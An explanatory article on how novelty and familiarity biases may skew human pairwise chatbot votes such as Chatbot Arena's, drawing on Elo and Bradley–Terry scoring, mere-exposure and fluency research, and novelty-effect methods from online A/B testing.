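# Novelty and familiarity biases in human preference comparisons of chatbots

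## What a side-by-side chatbot comparison measures

In a pairwise comparison of chatbots, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or that they tie. Many requests to chatbots, such as for advice or a poem, have no single correct answer, so developers and researchers rely heavily on these judgments. Public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots. Developers also use them to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use those scores to train the chatbot.

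Side-by-side comparisons treat a person's choice as a sign of quality, but some of that choice may have other causes. After months of reading similar replies, a person may pick an answer because it is new to them. This novelty effect fades as they get used to the new kind of answer. A person may also show familiarity bias, picking an answer because it resembles what they have often read, even though the other is just as good. The two effects can favor different answers, and a single vote doesn't show how much of the preference comes from quality, novelty or familiarity.

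### One vote on Arena

The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a free website that the research organization LMSYS launched in 2023 and that a company now runs under the name Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can keep chatting with both, then presses one of four buttons to pick either model, call a tie or reject the two as bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote. It draws two new models after every vote, according to Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026.

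According to Arena's *FAQ*, only blind votes, those cast before the models' names appear, count toward the rankings. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't count. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper, describes a further precaution, a keyword filter that drops conversations mentioning a model or company by name.

According to the same paper, the site collects comparisons instead of grades because thousands of strangers will not apply one grading rubric consistently, but each of them can say which of two answers they prefer. In *How It Works*, Arena tells voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs", so correctness, length, tone and layout can all count.

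To test how well the votes track quality, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students worked blind, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73 to 83% of the time, and with each other 79 to 90% of the time. The paper attributes most of the difference to voters missing factual errors. Much of the agreement could be chance, though. GPT-4-Turbo won 76 to 89% of the battles, depending on the judge, and two people voting independently at those rates would agree 67 to 75% of the time if neither called a tie. Agreement rates also can't reveal a bias that the voters and students share.

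### The same judgment as paid work

Training data comes from a more controlled version of the task. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 paid annotators. Each annotator reads a prompt written by someone else and two responses from different models, then picks a point on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale has no midpoint, but annotators can declare that neither response is valid. They must explain each verdict in 10 to 50 words, and they may search the web but may not use a language model.

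Three to five people judge every pair, and Wang and colleagues keep the three verdicts that lie closest together. They discard the pair as too subjective or too carelessly judged if even those three differ by more than two steps. This removes one person's quirks but not a preference that most annotators share, and a taste for the usual chatbot style, if it exists, could well be one.

The annotators' written reasons offer a partial check. For an earlier dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort these reasons by topic. Factors close to helpfulness appeared in 90.1% of them, style in 5.9%, and agreement with the user's own views or wording in 1.4%. Annotators had instructions to judge substance, and the low figure for style suggests that they tried. But their stated reasons are weak evidence about influences they may not notice. Someone who finds an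 answer easier to read because its layout is familiar will probably write that it was clearer.

### Better, or good enough

Voters use three of Arena's four buttons to judge the two answers relative to each other. The fourth, "Both are bad," is an absolute judgment that neither answer is good enough, which depends on the voter's own standard.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, write this down as a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities qA and qB, and holds a threshold r that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both when

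max(qA, qB) < r

and otherwise chooses the better one. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4 to some reader. With a threshold of 5, the reader votes for A. Raise the threshold to 7 and the same reader, facing the same answers, votes "both are bad", although A is still the better of the two.

Novelty and familiarity can therefore affect a vote in two ways. First, they can make one answer seem better or worse compared with the other, which changes the relative verdict. If they affect both answers equally, the order stays the same, which is a real strength of the pairwise design. Second, they can change how good an answer must be for a person to choose it, as when someone who has grown used to better chatbots expects more. Chen and colleagues point out that this may also change the relative results slightly. A higher threshold changes which comparisons still end in a choice, and the stronger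 model's share of those choices stays the same only if the comparisons that drop out resemble the ones that remain.

In the log of 1.8 million blind battles that Chen and colleagues studied, from May 2023 to August 2024, 17.0% of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, so users picked a winner in fewer than two in three battles. Analysts differ on how to score "both are bad" votes. A user in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *Human level representation?*, quoted scoring code for the leaderboard that counted them as ties, worth half a win for each side. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of later Arena votes, gives a tie half a point and a "both are bad" vote zero.

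### From votes to Elo points

Leaderboards condense the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a single strength score. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The difference between the two models' strengths, a − b, is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through the opponents they share.

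Leaderboards report the result on the scale that chess uses. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the conversion:

Elo points = constant + (400 / ln 10) × strength

One unit of log-odds equals about 174 rating points (400 / ln 10), and a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. The constant added to every rating is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings are meaningful.

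If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and multiplying that by 174 gives A a lead of about 70 points. But five of A's votes might have come from people who thought the answers equally good and chose A only because it felt fresh. If those five had voted for B, the score would have been 55 to 45 and A's lead about 35 points. Between closely matched models, each percentage point of votes changes the gap by roughly 7 points.

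The documentation for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, includes a sample ranking computed from votes released in July 2025. In that ranking, second place and tenth place are 37 points apart. A bias that shifted five votes in a hundred could move a model by nearly that much.

Two of Arena's scoring conventions affect how such a bias would show up. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls ratings together. If the 60-to-40 split held only among decisive votes, and 36% of all votes were ties or rejections scored as ties, the 70-point lead would shrink to about 45. In December 2023, the site also moved from a running Elo system, which gives recent games more weight, to Bradley–Terry, which assumes that a model's strength never changes and that the order of the games does not matter. These assumptions suit a model that stays the same after release, but they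 hide the fading of a novelty effect, because votes cast in the first week and votes cast six months later go into one average. Arena has since added style control, which estimates strength with length, formatting and similar features held equal.

### What "new" and "familiar" can mean

"Novelty" and "familiarity" each cover several things, and hiding the chatbots' names blocks only some of them. In the table, "house style" means the length, formatting, tone and wording typical of one developer's models.

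| Sense | Can it act in a blind vote? |
|---|---|
| New: recently released | Only indirectly, through the text or through who turns up to vote |
| New: described as new | No, since the voter sees no description |
| New: unlike what the rater has read | Yes |
| Familiar: a known brand | Only if the voter guesses the developer |
| Familiar: a model the rater uses daily | Yes, through its house style, even unrecognized |
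| Familiar: conventional text | Yes |

A newly released model doesn't necessarily have an unfamiliar style. A model released yesterday may write the most conventional prose on the site, so its high score could come from familiarity. Novelty could also raise the score of an old model with an odd style.

Blind voting hides a model's release date, but voters can still know that a new model has been released. Arena tells its community when it adds a public model and may show new models more often, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its leaderboard policy as of April 2026. Chiang and colleagues saw voting spike when new models arrived, and they expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest systems. Voters in a launch week may therefore differ from those in a quiet week, and some are hoping to try the new model. Unreleased models complicate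 this further because they run under codenames. Under the policy, Arena marks scores based on votes cast before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive afterward.

Brands are the harder case. Hiding them makes sense because a name can affect ratings. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reviews earlier research in which participants rated content more favorably when it carried the name of a human expert. But hiding a chatbot's name leaves its writing style visible. The classifiers in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) could tell which model had written a text, and they did about as well after another model had paraphrased it.

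It is uncertain whether human voters can tell one chatbot from another, as a brand effect in a blind vote would require. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. But in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators correctly distinguished human from machine-written text 87.6% of the time across nine languages. The gap suggests that some readers are far better at this than others. Neither study asked people to distinguish between chatbots.

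People may not need to recognize a chatbot to favor its answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight AI models rank answers to medical questions, including their own answers. On 200 questions that the models ranked both with and without names, showing the names made self-preference slightly weaker, by about a tenth of a rank. The models therefore favored their own answers mostly because of the text, not the names. This result cannot settle how people behave, but it shows that blinding can leave a preference for a particular style intact.

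### When a preference is a bias

A person who likes short answers and votes for them has not made a mistake, because Arena asks voters for their preferences. Whether a preference for a familiar style counts as a bias depends on what people later conclude from the vote.

A programmer who has used one chatbot every day for a year knows where it puts code and warnings, so she can skim its answers in seconds. If she picks the answer with that layout in a blind vote, her vote accurately reflects what works better for her. But it is poor evidence about which model other people should use, because readers with a different history would not find that layout as easy to skim.

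The effect on a ranking can be sizable even when every vote is reasonable. For example, two models might be equally good, but seven in ten voters use the first one daily and three in ten use the second. If habit raises each voter's chance of picking their usual style from 50% to 55%, the first model wins 52% of the votes and leads by about 14 Elo points. This lead comes entirely from the first model's larger market share. It would reverse if the second model had more users, and it would shrink as people got used to the other layout.

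Novelty raises the same problem over time. An unusual answer may delight a voter on first reading, and that delight is real, even if brief. But people consult leaderboards to choose a tool they will use for months, and developers train models on these votes for users who will read thousands of replies. Votes measure first impressions fairly, but they are less reliable as a measure of how people will feel about such answers after reading a hundred of them.

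## Why people might favor what is new or what is familiar

Psychological research gives reasons to expect both a novelty effect and a familiarity bias. Most of this research uses simple material, such as invented words, drawings and short melodies, so it supports predictions about chatbot votes but doesn't measure them. The predictions also conflict, because repetition makes things more pleasant under some conditions and tedious under others, and either could plausibly apply to a regular chatbot user.

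### Liking through repetition

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more because one has encountered it repeatedly, even without any reward. Robert Zajonc tested it in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) on 72 people who thought they were learning to pronounce foreign words. Each person saw twelve invented "Turkish" words at different frequencies, from never to 25 times, for about two seconds each time. Zajonc then told them the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, from 0 to 6, how good a thing each one meant. The average guess rose from 2.56 for unseen words to 3.61 for words seen 25 times. He varied which words each group saw often, so a few pleasant-sounding words could not explain the result.

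Participants had spoken the words aloud, so they might have liked the frequent ones because they were easier to say. Zajonc therefore repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, and ratings rose by 1.1 points. He also had people look at yearbook photographs of men and rate how much they might like each man. Those ratings rose by 0.8 points, and only 9 of the 12 photographs showed the rise.

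In Zajonc's experiments, ratings of liking grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 to 10 exposures should add as much liking as going from 10 to 100. If the same rule held for chatbots, someone who had read 1,000 answers in one chatbot's style would need to read only about 30 in a rival's style to close half the gap in liking. Zajonc tested no more than 25 exposures, far fewer than 1,000, but the calculation suggests that an unfamiliar style need not stay at a disadvantage for long.

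Zajonc reviews one experiment that is close to a pairwise comparison. Becknell, Wilson and Baird (1963) showed women slides of nonsense syllables between one and ten times, then offered them pairs of boxes of stockings with those syllables as brand names. The women tended to choose the name they had seen more often.

Zajonc also argued that people and animals turn toward new things because an unfamiliar object might be dangerous, and that looking at it is no sign of liking it. He cites work by Harrison, who had one group of people rate how much they liked various items and measured how much another group explored them. The items people explored most were generally the least liked, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. By the same reasoning, a rush of visitors to try a new chatbot would be weak evidence that they prefer its answers.

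Later research supports the mere exposure effect but limits it. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, consider it robust across faces, words and melodies, and cite a 1989 meta-analysis by Robert Bornstein. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking first rises with repetition and then falls. This pattern appeared for visual but not auditory material, and for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute. Reading a chatbot's answer often takes between ten seconds and a minute, which is outside those ranges.

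Four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, described in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022), failed to replicate the preference for familiar faces. Each tested 50 younger and 50 older adults, who saw photographs of faces a varying number of times and later rated how much they would like each person. Repetition did not affect the ratings. Participants did rate younger faces higher, so the method could detect an effect. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to judge a stranger by their face. That reluctance would not apply to judging a text. Zajonc's results were also least consistent for faces.

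### Ease of reading

Chatbot users almost never read the same answer twice, but the same pattern recurs across answers, such as a short summary, a bulleted list and an offer of further help. Familiarity can influence votes only if people's liking for earlier answers extends to new answers with the same pattern.

Reber and colleagues describe experiments in which people preferred new items that resembled ones they had already seen. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) showed participants strings of letters that followed hidden rules. When the participants later rated new strings, they preferred those that obeyed the rules. In another experiment, people studied dot patterns built around a common prototype. They later preferred the prototype, which they had not seen, to other new patterns, and falsely remembered having seen it. A new chatbot might benefit in the same way if its prose is close to the average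 of what a voter has read from other chatbots, because it may then feel familiar on the day of its release.

Reber and colleagues attribute these results to processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. They propose that easy processing is mildly pleasant, and that people mistake this pleasure for a merit of the thing itself. Repetition is only one way to make processing easier. In one experiment, participants read a word before seeing each picture. They liked the picture most when the word named it, less when the word was related, such as "key" before a picture of a lock, and least when the word was unrelated.

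The theory also implies that people will discount the pleasure if they think it comes from something other than what they are judging. When experimenters told participants that background music might be influencing their feelings, related words no longer made the pictures more likable. Voters might make a similar correction if they realized that an answer was easy to read only because its layout was familiar, but few are likely to consider why it was easy to read.

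How long people look also matters. Reber and Schwarz (2001) showed people circles that contrasted strongly or weakly with their background. Stronger contrast made the circles more attractive at short viewing times but not at ten seconds, when even a faint circle is easy to see. Familiar formatting should therefore help most when a voter skims two long answers and least when an annotator studies them for several minutes.

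Having to give reasons may also change the choice. In a 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues, cited by Reber and colleagues, people who had to explain why they liked a poster were later less happy with the one they took home than people who didn't have to explain. NVIDIA's paid annotators must explain every verdict, while Arena's visitors only press a button. The annotators may rely less on how easy an answer feels to take in, but that doesn't make their choices a better guide to what people will enjoy over time.

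Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators favor conventional text, drawing on both mere exposure and fluency. They measure how conventional a text is by its typicality, which is its probability under a language model trained on general text. But typicality reflects what is common in writing as a whole, and a particular voter may be used to something quite different.

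### Boredom and complexity

People usually prefer a chord to a single note, which suggests that ease of processing isn't all that matters. In 1971 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking follows an inverted U, rising with complexity up to a moderate level and then falling. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues) reports that studies still don't converge in support of this curve, perhaps partly because researchers have treated complexity as one quality when it is several. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) describes a wider conflict between studies in which people prefer things that are easy to process and studies that link preference to difficulty.

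Berlyne's curve concerns complexity, but it suggests why repetition could eventually bore people. Each reading makes a demanding text easier, in effect moving it toward the simple end of the curve. Rereading should therefore make an overly complex text more pleasant and a simple one duller. This fits Reber and colleagues' report that mere exposure effects are easier to obtain with complex pictures than with simple ones.

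Experiments have also found that repetition can first increase liking and then reduce it. Van den Bergh and Vrana (1998) found that liking rose over the first nine exposures. By 27 exposures, it had risen further if the repetition was hard to notice but had fallen if it was obvious. In Alpert (1953), listeners at first disliked sounds with unfamiliar rhythms, then came to like them, and grew indifferent after more repetitions.

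Reber and colleagues explain the decline as discounting. Once people notice the repetition, they attribute the ease of processing to it and stop counting that ease in the thing's favor. Discounting can only remove the liking that familiarity added, so if people came to like a style less than they did at first, something like boredom would also have to be involved.

Users probably react differently to repetition they notice in a chatbot's answers than to repetition they don't. A stock opening phrase or a repeated metaphor is easy to notice, so it could quickly become irritating. Putting the main point first is harder to notice and may keep making answers easier to read. A user could therefore be tired of a chatbot's wording and still prefer how it structures its answers.

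### Attachment to the current option

People may also favor an option because they already have it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested this with questionnaires given to 486 economics students. In one scenario, some students imagined inheriting money and choosing among investments. Others imagined inheriting a portfolio that already contained one of those investments and deciding whether to keep it. Students chose an option more often when the question presented it as the current one. The bias was weaker when they had a strong preference, and relatively stronger with more options.

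Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolate from their results to estimate that, in a hypothetical election between two equally popular candidates, the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. The same split between two chatbots would equal a gap of about 63 Elo points. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication of their work in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants, found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios it tested.

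But this bias requires people to know which option they usually choose, and in a blind vote they don't. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a 1980 advertisement in which the brewer Schlitz gave 100 committed Budweiser drinkers both beers in unmarked containers on live television. Between 45% and 55% said they preferred Schlitz, so their loyalty to Budweiser evidently had little to do with a taste they could recognize without the label.

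Coca-Cola's change of recipe in 1985 is a similar case. Tasters preferred the new drink by a large margin in blind tests, but the original later outsold it three to one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to loyalty to the status quo. Another possible reason is that the new recipe was sweeter, and a sweeter drink may be more pleasant for a sip than for a whole bottle.

Status quo bias should matter when people choose between chatbots by name, or when a company replaces one they use. It should have little effect on Arena's rankings unless voters recognize their usual chatbot. Labels can also make people favor what is new. In an experiment in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026), up to 77% of participants favored whichever of two functionally identical products was labeled "new," but blind voters don't see such a label.

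### A moving standard

According to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory (1964), as Chen and colleagues explain it, people judge each new thing against a reference level that pools their past experiences. When the things around them improve, this level rises, and something that has not changed seems worse. Because the level reflects long experience, a single excellent answer should barely move it.

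Helson's theory doesn't favor either new or familiar answers in a side-by-side vote. Suppose a voter perceives two answers as having qualities qA and qB, and judges each against a reference level L. The difference between the two judgments is

(qA − L) − (qB − L) = qA − qB

The reference level cancels out when a person compares two responses, so it matters mainly for absolute verdicts such as "both are bad." Chen and colleagues use the theory to explain rising standards on Arena.

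### When each tendency should win

The most obvious factor is how much of a chatbot's writing a person has already read. Someone new to chatbots is on the rising part of the curve, where each encounter makes a style easier to read and more pleasant. Someone who has used one chatbot daily for a year has seen its habits far more than 27 times, the point where obvious repetition lowered liking in Van den Bergh and Vrana's experiment. Heavy users may be less eager for change than this result suggests, because the experiment repeated the same items, while a chatbot's answers have new content each time, which may postpone boredom considerably. No laboratory result shows where on the curve a daily user would be.

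The time between encounters probably matters too. Zajonc discusses experiments in which people repeat a word two or three times a second for 15 seconds until it seems to lose its meaning, although other studies failed to find this effect. He also cites Moore and Gilliland (1924), who played records to students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz records did not change. These results tentatively suggest that someone who reads chatbot answers for hours a day would tire of a style sooner than someone who asks one question a week, though Zajonc notes that many of the early music studies were poorly controlled. Montoya and colleagues also found that liking eventually declined whether experimenters repeated one item in a row or mixed it with others, so spacing may only delay boredom.

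The complexity of an answer can affect whether people prefer a familiar or an unusual one. An unfamiliar structure makes an explanation of a difficult proof even harder to follow, so a reader will probably prefer the usual layout. A short joke takes little effort to read, so the reader can enjoy an unusual one. What counts as difficult also depends on expertise. Reber and colleagues note that people without musical training prefer typical chord progressions, while experts do not. Experienced chatbot users might likewise be more open to unusual answers than beginners are.

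These conditions suggest that people should favor a familiar style when they read quickly, use chatbots only occasionally or face difficult material. Heavy users who are tired of a chatbot's noticeable habit should favor a new style, as long as the new answer is still easy to read. The balance could therefore differ between Arena's enthusiasts and paid annotators, and between requests for poems and requests for working code.

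### Adding both biases to the choice model

The Bradley–Terry model can include both tendencies. With a novelty term and a familiarity term, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

log-odds = (qA − qB) + n(NA − NB) + f(FA − FB)

qA and qB are the quality of each answer as the voter would judge it without either bias. NA and NB measure how new each answer's style is to the voter, from 0 to 1, and FA and FB measure how closely that style resembles what the voter has often read. The weights n and f determine how strongly the differences in novelty and familiarity affect the vote.

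Suppose two answers are equally good. A is in a completely new style, so NA is 1 and FA is 0, while B is in the voter's usual style, so NB is 0 and FB is 1. If n is 0.2 and f is 0.3, A gains 0.2 from novelty and B gains 0.3 from familiarity. A's log-odds of winning are then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is equivalent to being rated about 17 Elo points below B.

Votes from a single moment may reveal only this net effect. If newness is simply the opposite of familiarity, so that N = 1 − F, the two terms combine into

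(f − n)(FA − FB)

Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 would then produce the same votes as weights of 0 and 0.1. To tell the two pairs apart, researchers need votes from people with different histories, or from the same people as they get used to a style.

The equation also shows that neither bias matters when two answers are equally new and equally familiar to a voter, because both differences are zero and only quality is left. Two models that launch in the same week with equally unusual styles may both gain on older models, but the comparison between them stays fair. If every developer adopted the same layout, readers might enjoy all chatbots more without any change in the rankings.

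### A lead from daily use

Biases can also cancel between voters. For example, two models, A and B, might be equally good. Half the voters use A every day, and their familiarity with its style adds 0.3 to its log-odds of winning. The other half have no habit that favors either model.

The daily users choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57.4%, and the others choose it 50% of the time. Overall, A wins 53.7% of the votes. The log-odds of that share are about 0.149. Multiplying by 174 converts this to a lead of about 26 Elo points over an equally good model.

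If the other half used B every day and gave it the same advantage, each vote would still be biased, but the biases would cancel out and the lead would disappear. A smaller developer can also benefit from a popular rival's users if its models write in a similar style.

### A launch bonus that fades

Novelty can also make a model's rating depend on when people vote. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as older models, but its unusual style gives it a bonus of 0.3 log-odds at launch, or 52 Elo points. The bonus halves every four weeks as voters get used to the style. The model does not change, and votes arrive at a steady rate.

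A leaderboard that pools all the votes since launch reports roughly the average bonus over that period. After T weeks, this average is

52 × (4 / (T × ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−T/4))

After 12 weeks, the pooled rating is about 22 points too high, although the current novelty bonus has fallen to about 7. The rating remains too high for months after most of the novelty has worn off.

| Weeks since launch | Current bonus (Elo points) | Bonus in the pooled rating |
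|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 52 |
| 4 | 26 | 38 |
| 8 | 13 | 28 |
| 12 | 7 | 22 |
| 24 | 1 | 12 |

Assuming steady voting probably understates the bonus, since Chiang and colleagues saw votes spike when new models arrived. If people cast twice as many votes in the first four weeks as in each of the next two four-week periods, the pooled bonus at 12 weeks would be about 26 points. Rating the model only on recent votes would remove most of the excess, but the rating would be less precise because it would use fewer votes.

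A model's rating could stay level even as novelty and familiarity biases change. For example, if an unusual style gains 0.3 log-odds from novelty and loses 0.3 from unfamiliarity, and both effects halve every four weeks, they always cancel and the rating doesn't move. A steady rating after launch therefore can't show that voters have neither bias. A falling rating is more informative, but it suggests a fading novelty effect only if the model, its opponents, the voters and their prompts have stayed comparable.

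## Novelty and primacy effects in online product experiments

Companies that run websites and apps have studied novelty effects for years, because they need to know whether users' first response to a change will last. Their main tool is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two groups. The control group (A) keeps the existing product, the treatment group (B) gets a version with one change, and the company compares what the groups do. Holidays, news and competitors' moves affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change.

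This difference, the treatment effect, can change as users learn. It shrinks when people try a feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, which is a novelty effect. It grows when a new layout at first slows down people who are used to the old one, then helps them once they have learned it. Experimenters call this a primacy effect, although it is unrelated to the order in which people see two options.

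*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a short-lived gain in Microsoft's Edge browser, which lists a user's favorite sites on each new tab. Many users had never added a site to the list. In a four-week test, the treatment group got a single on-screen prompt to add one, and clicks on the listed sites rose by 2.07%. The team found a large increase during the visit in which the prompt appeared, but no detectable difference in later visits.

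Clicks can also rise because people are confused. On the MSN homepage, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the desktop Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it by 27%. Dmitriev and colleagues believe that people kept clicking because they expected it to open their webmail. The extra clicks declined day by day, and the team stopped the test early. A pairwise vote is less ambiguous than a click because it records a judgment.

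### Subtracting the control group's trend

A graph of daily results often doesn't show clearly whether an effect is fading. In the mail-button test, the margin of error for the first day overlapped with that of almost every later day. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, proposed a formal test based on difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over time.

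They model the average of some measure, such as clicks per user, in each period t:

control average = α + β(t)

treatment average = α + β(t) + τ + δ(t)

Here α is the baseline and β(t) is whatever is peculiar to the period, such as a holiday. The immediate effect of the change is τ, and δ(t) is what users have learned since the first period, so δ(1) is zero. If T(t) and C(t) are the averages observed in the treatment and control groups, the estimate of learning is

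δ(t) = [T(t) − T(1)] − [C(t) − C(1)]

The treatment group's change since the first period includes both user learning and calendar effects. Subtracting the control group's change, which includes only calendar effects, leaves the learning. The baseline and the immediate effect of the treatment cancel because they are the same in every period.

Suppose week 2 of an experiment includes a holiday. Treatment users average 5.5 clicks in week 1 and 4.8 in week 2, while control users average 5.0 and then 4.6. Clicks fell by 0.7 in the treatment group and 0.4 in the control group, so δ(2), the difference between these changes, is −0.3. The effect of the treatment shrank from 0.5 clicks to 0.2, which looks like a novelty effect. In the mail-button test, the same calculation gave a negative δ with a p-value of 0.008, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a change.

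Sadeghi and colleagues also report a test with about 300,000 users in each group. After an update to a Microsoft application, treatment users saw a special page about what had changed, while control users saw the regular page with a small notice in the corner.

| Period | Effect on views of the regular page | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | −5.07% | 0.00001 |
| Week 1 | −3.11% | 0.0004 |
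| Week 2 | −1.54% | 0.07 |
| Week 3 | −1.23% | 0.16 |

For this test they used a quicker version of the estimator, which splits each user's time in the experiment in half. They found significant learning in week 1 and none in weeks 2 and 3, and concluded that the change had no long-term effect on page views. But page views could have recovered simply because the treatment was over, not because users had learned anything. The special page appeared only at the first launch after the update, and from then on both groups saw the same thing.

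The formula detects any change in the effect over time, so attributing a change to learning requires further assumptions. The effect must not vary with the date for other reasons, as it would if a feature were more useful at weekends. Users must stay identifiable, because someone who clears their cookies looks like a new user. One user's experience also must not influence another's, which is doubtful for anything people discuss or share.

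If an effect is still changing when the test ends, Sadeghi and colleagues fit an exponential curve to the estimates and use the level it approaches as a forecast of the long-term effect. The forecast depends on the effect actually following an exponential curve.

### Comparing long and short exposure

Google's search advertising team had a harder version of the problem because what users learn is often much subtler than the immediate effect of a change, according to Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. A small seasonal shift in the immediate effect could hide this learning, and the team found it basically impossible to correct for such shifts with a statistical model. They solved the problem by showing both groups the same thing when they took the measurement.

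One way to measure how past experience with a product affects users' behavior is to keep comparing the two groups after the test ends. One group uses version A for months while the other uses version B, and then everyone gets the same version. Any remaining difference in behavior must come from the groups' past experience. This works well, but the team can't measure the effect until the test is over.

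Their other design gives results along the way. One set of users gets version B every day. The team also keeps a large pool of people who normally get version A, and each day it picks a new random sample from the pool to see B for that day only. On any given day, then, long-exposed and newly exposed users are both looking at B:

learned effect on day t = average for long-exposed users − average for newly exposed users

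The team used this comparison to study "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", a falling or rising tendency to click on ads. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click drifted toward a new level, roughly along exponential curves with a common learning rate. Hohnhold and O'Brien reported in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the direction of the drift depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. They measured quality by how relevant an ad was and how good its landing page was.

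A short test could make extra ads look profitable because people had not yet learned to ignore them. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that users and the business benefited.

These results complicate the idea that a learned response is a bias, because Google's users had learned something true about the ads. Chatbot users might likewise enjoy a confident style at first, then like it less after catching several confident mistakes. Their later votes would be better informed than their first ones.

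LinkedIn repeated the design with logged-in members, which avoids the problem of cookies. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (2019), Yan, Tiwana and colleagues showed groups of about a million members a fixed density of ads for roughly three months. A pool of about 50 million members usually saw the normal density and had a 0.42% chance of seeing the experimental one. The learned effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate effects, and most were still growing after three months.

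Daily LinkedIn users settled into their new behavior quickly, while people who had not visited in the previous month took much longer. If chatbot users behave similarly, Arena's regulars would get used to a new style sooner than its occasional visitors. How quickly a model's novelty appears to fade would then depend partly on the mix of regular and occasional voters.

### Which method is more precise

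Google's design needs many groups, so each one is small. With n users split over k groups, the variance of the learning estimate is 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance between users. For Microsoft's difference-in-differences method, it is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between one person's behavior in two periods. A two-week test with daily periods needs 15 groups under Google's design. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is then 30σ²/n for Google's design and 4σ²/n for Microsoft's, so Microsoft's estimate is much more precise.

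In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) found the reverse. They added artificial novelty effects to two weeks of click data from 41,768 users and tried to recover them in 100 simulations. The 95% confidence interval was on average 1.08 wide for difference-in-differences and 0.76 wide for Google's method. Difference-in-differences was probably less precise mainly because users joined throughout the simulated tests, and it ignores everyone who arrives after the start.

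Their own estimator compares every earlier cohort with people who are just joining and gives more weight to the more precise comparisons. This narrowed the interval to 0.38. People also come to a leaderboard at different times, so this estimator would be a more natural starting point than the Microsoft formula.

In another set of simulations in the same paper, a change that initially raised clicks had almost no long-term effect on the users who stayed, but it drove others away and lowered total clicks. Voters who tire of a chatbot's style may likewise stop voting, and the remaining votes would make the style's appeal look more durable than it was.

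### Trends that come from averaging

Many apparent novelty effects are not real. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, show a graph from a Microsoft A/A test, in which both groups get exactly the same product. The graph seems to show a new feature starting badly and improving for four days, and someone hoping for success would conclude that users were getting used to it.

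The apparent improvement came from plotting cumulative results, in which each point averages all the data collected so far. The first point rests on one day of data and can easily be far from the true value. As more data comes in, the average moves toward the true value, which looks like a trend. In a 21-day test of a change with no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the final result, and the cumulative result after two days still has a 55% chance.

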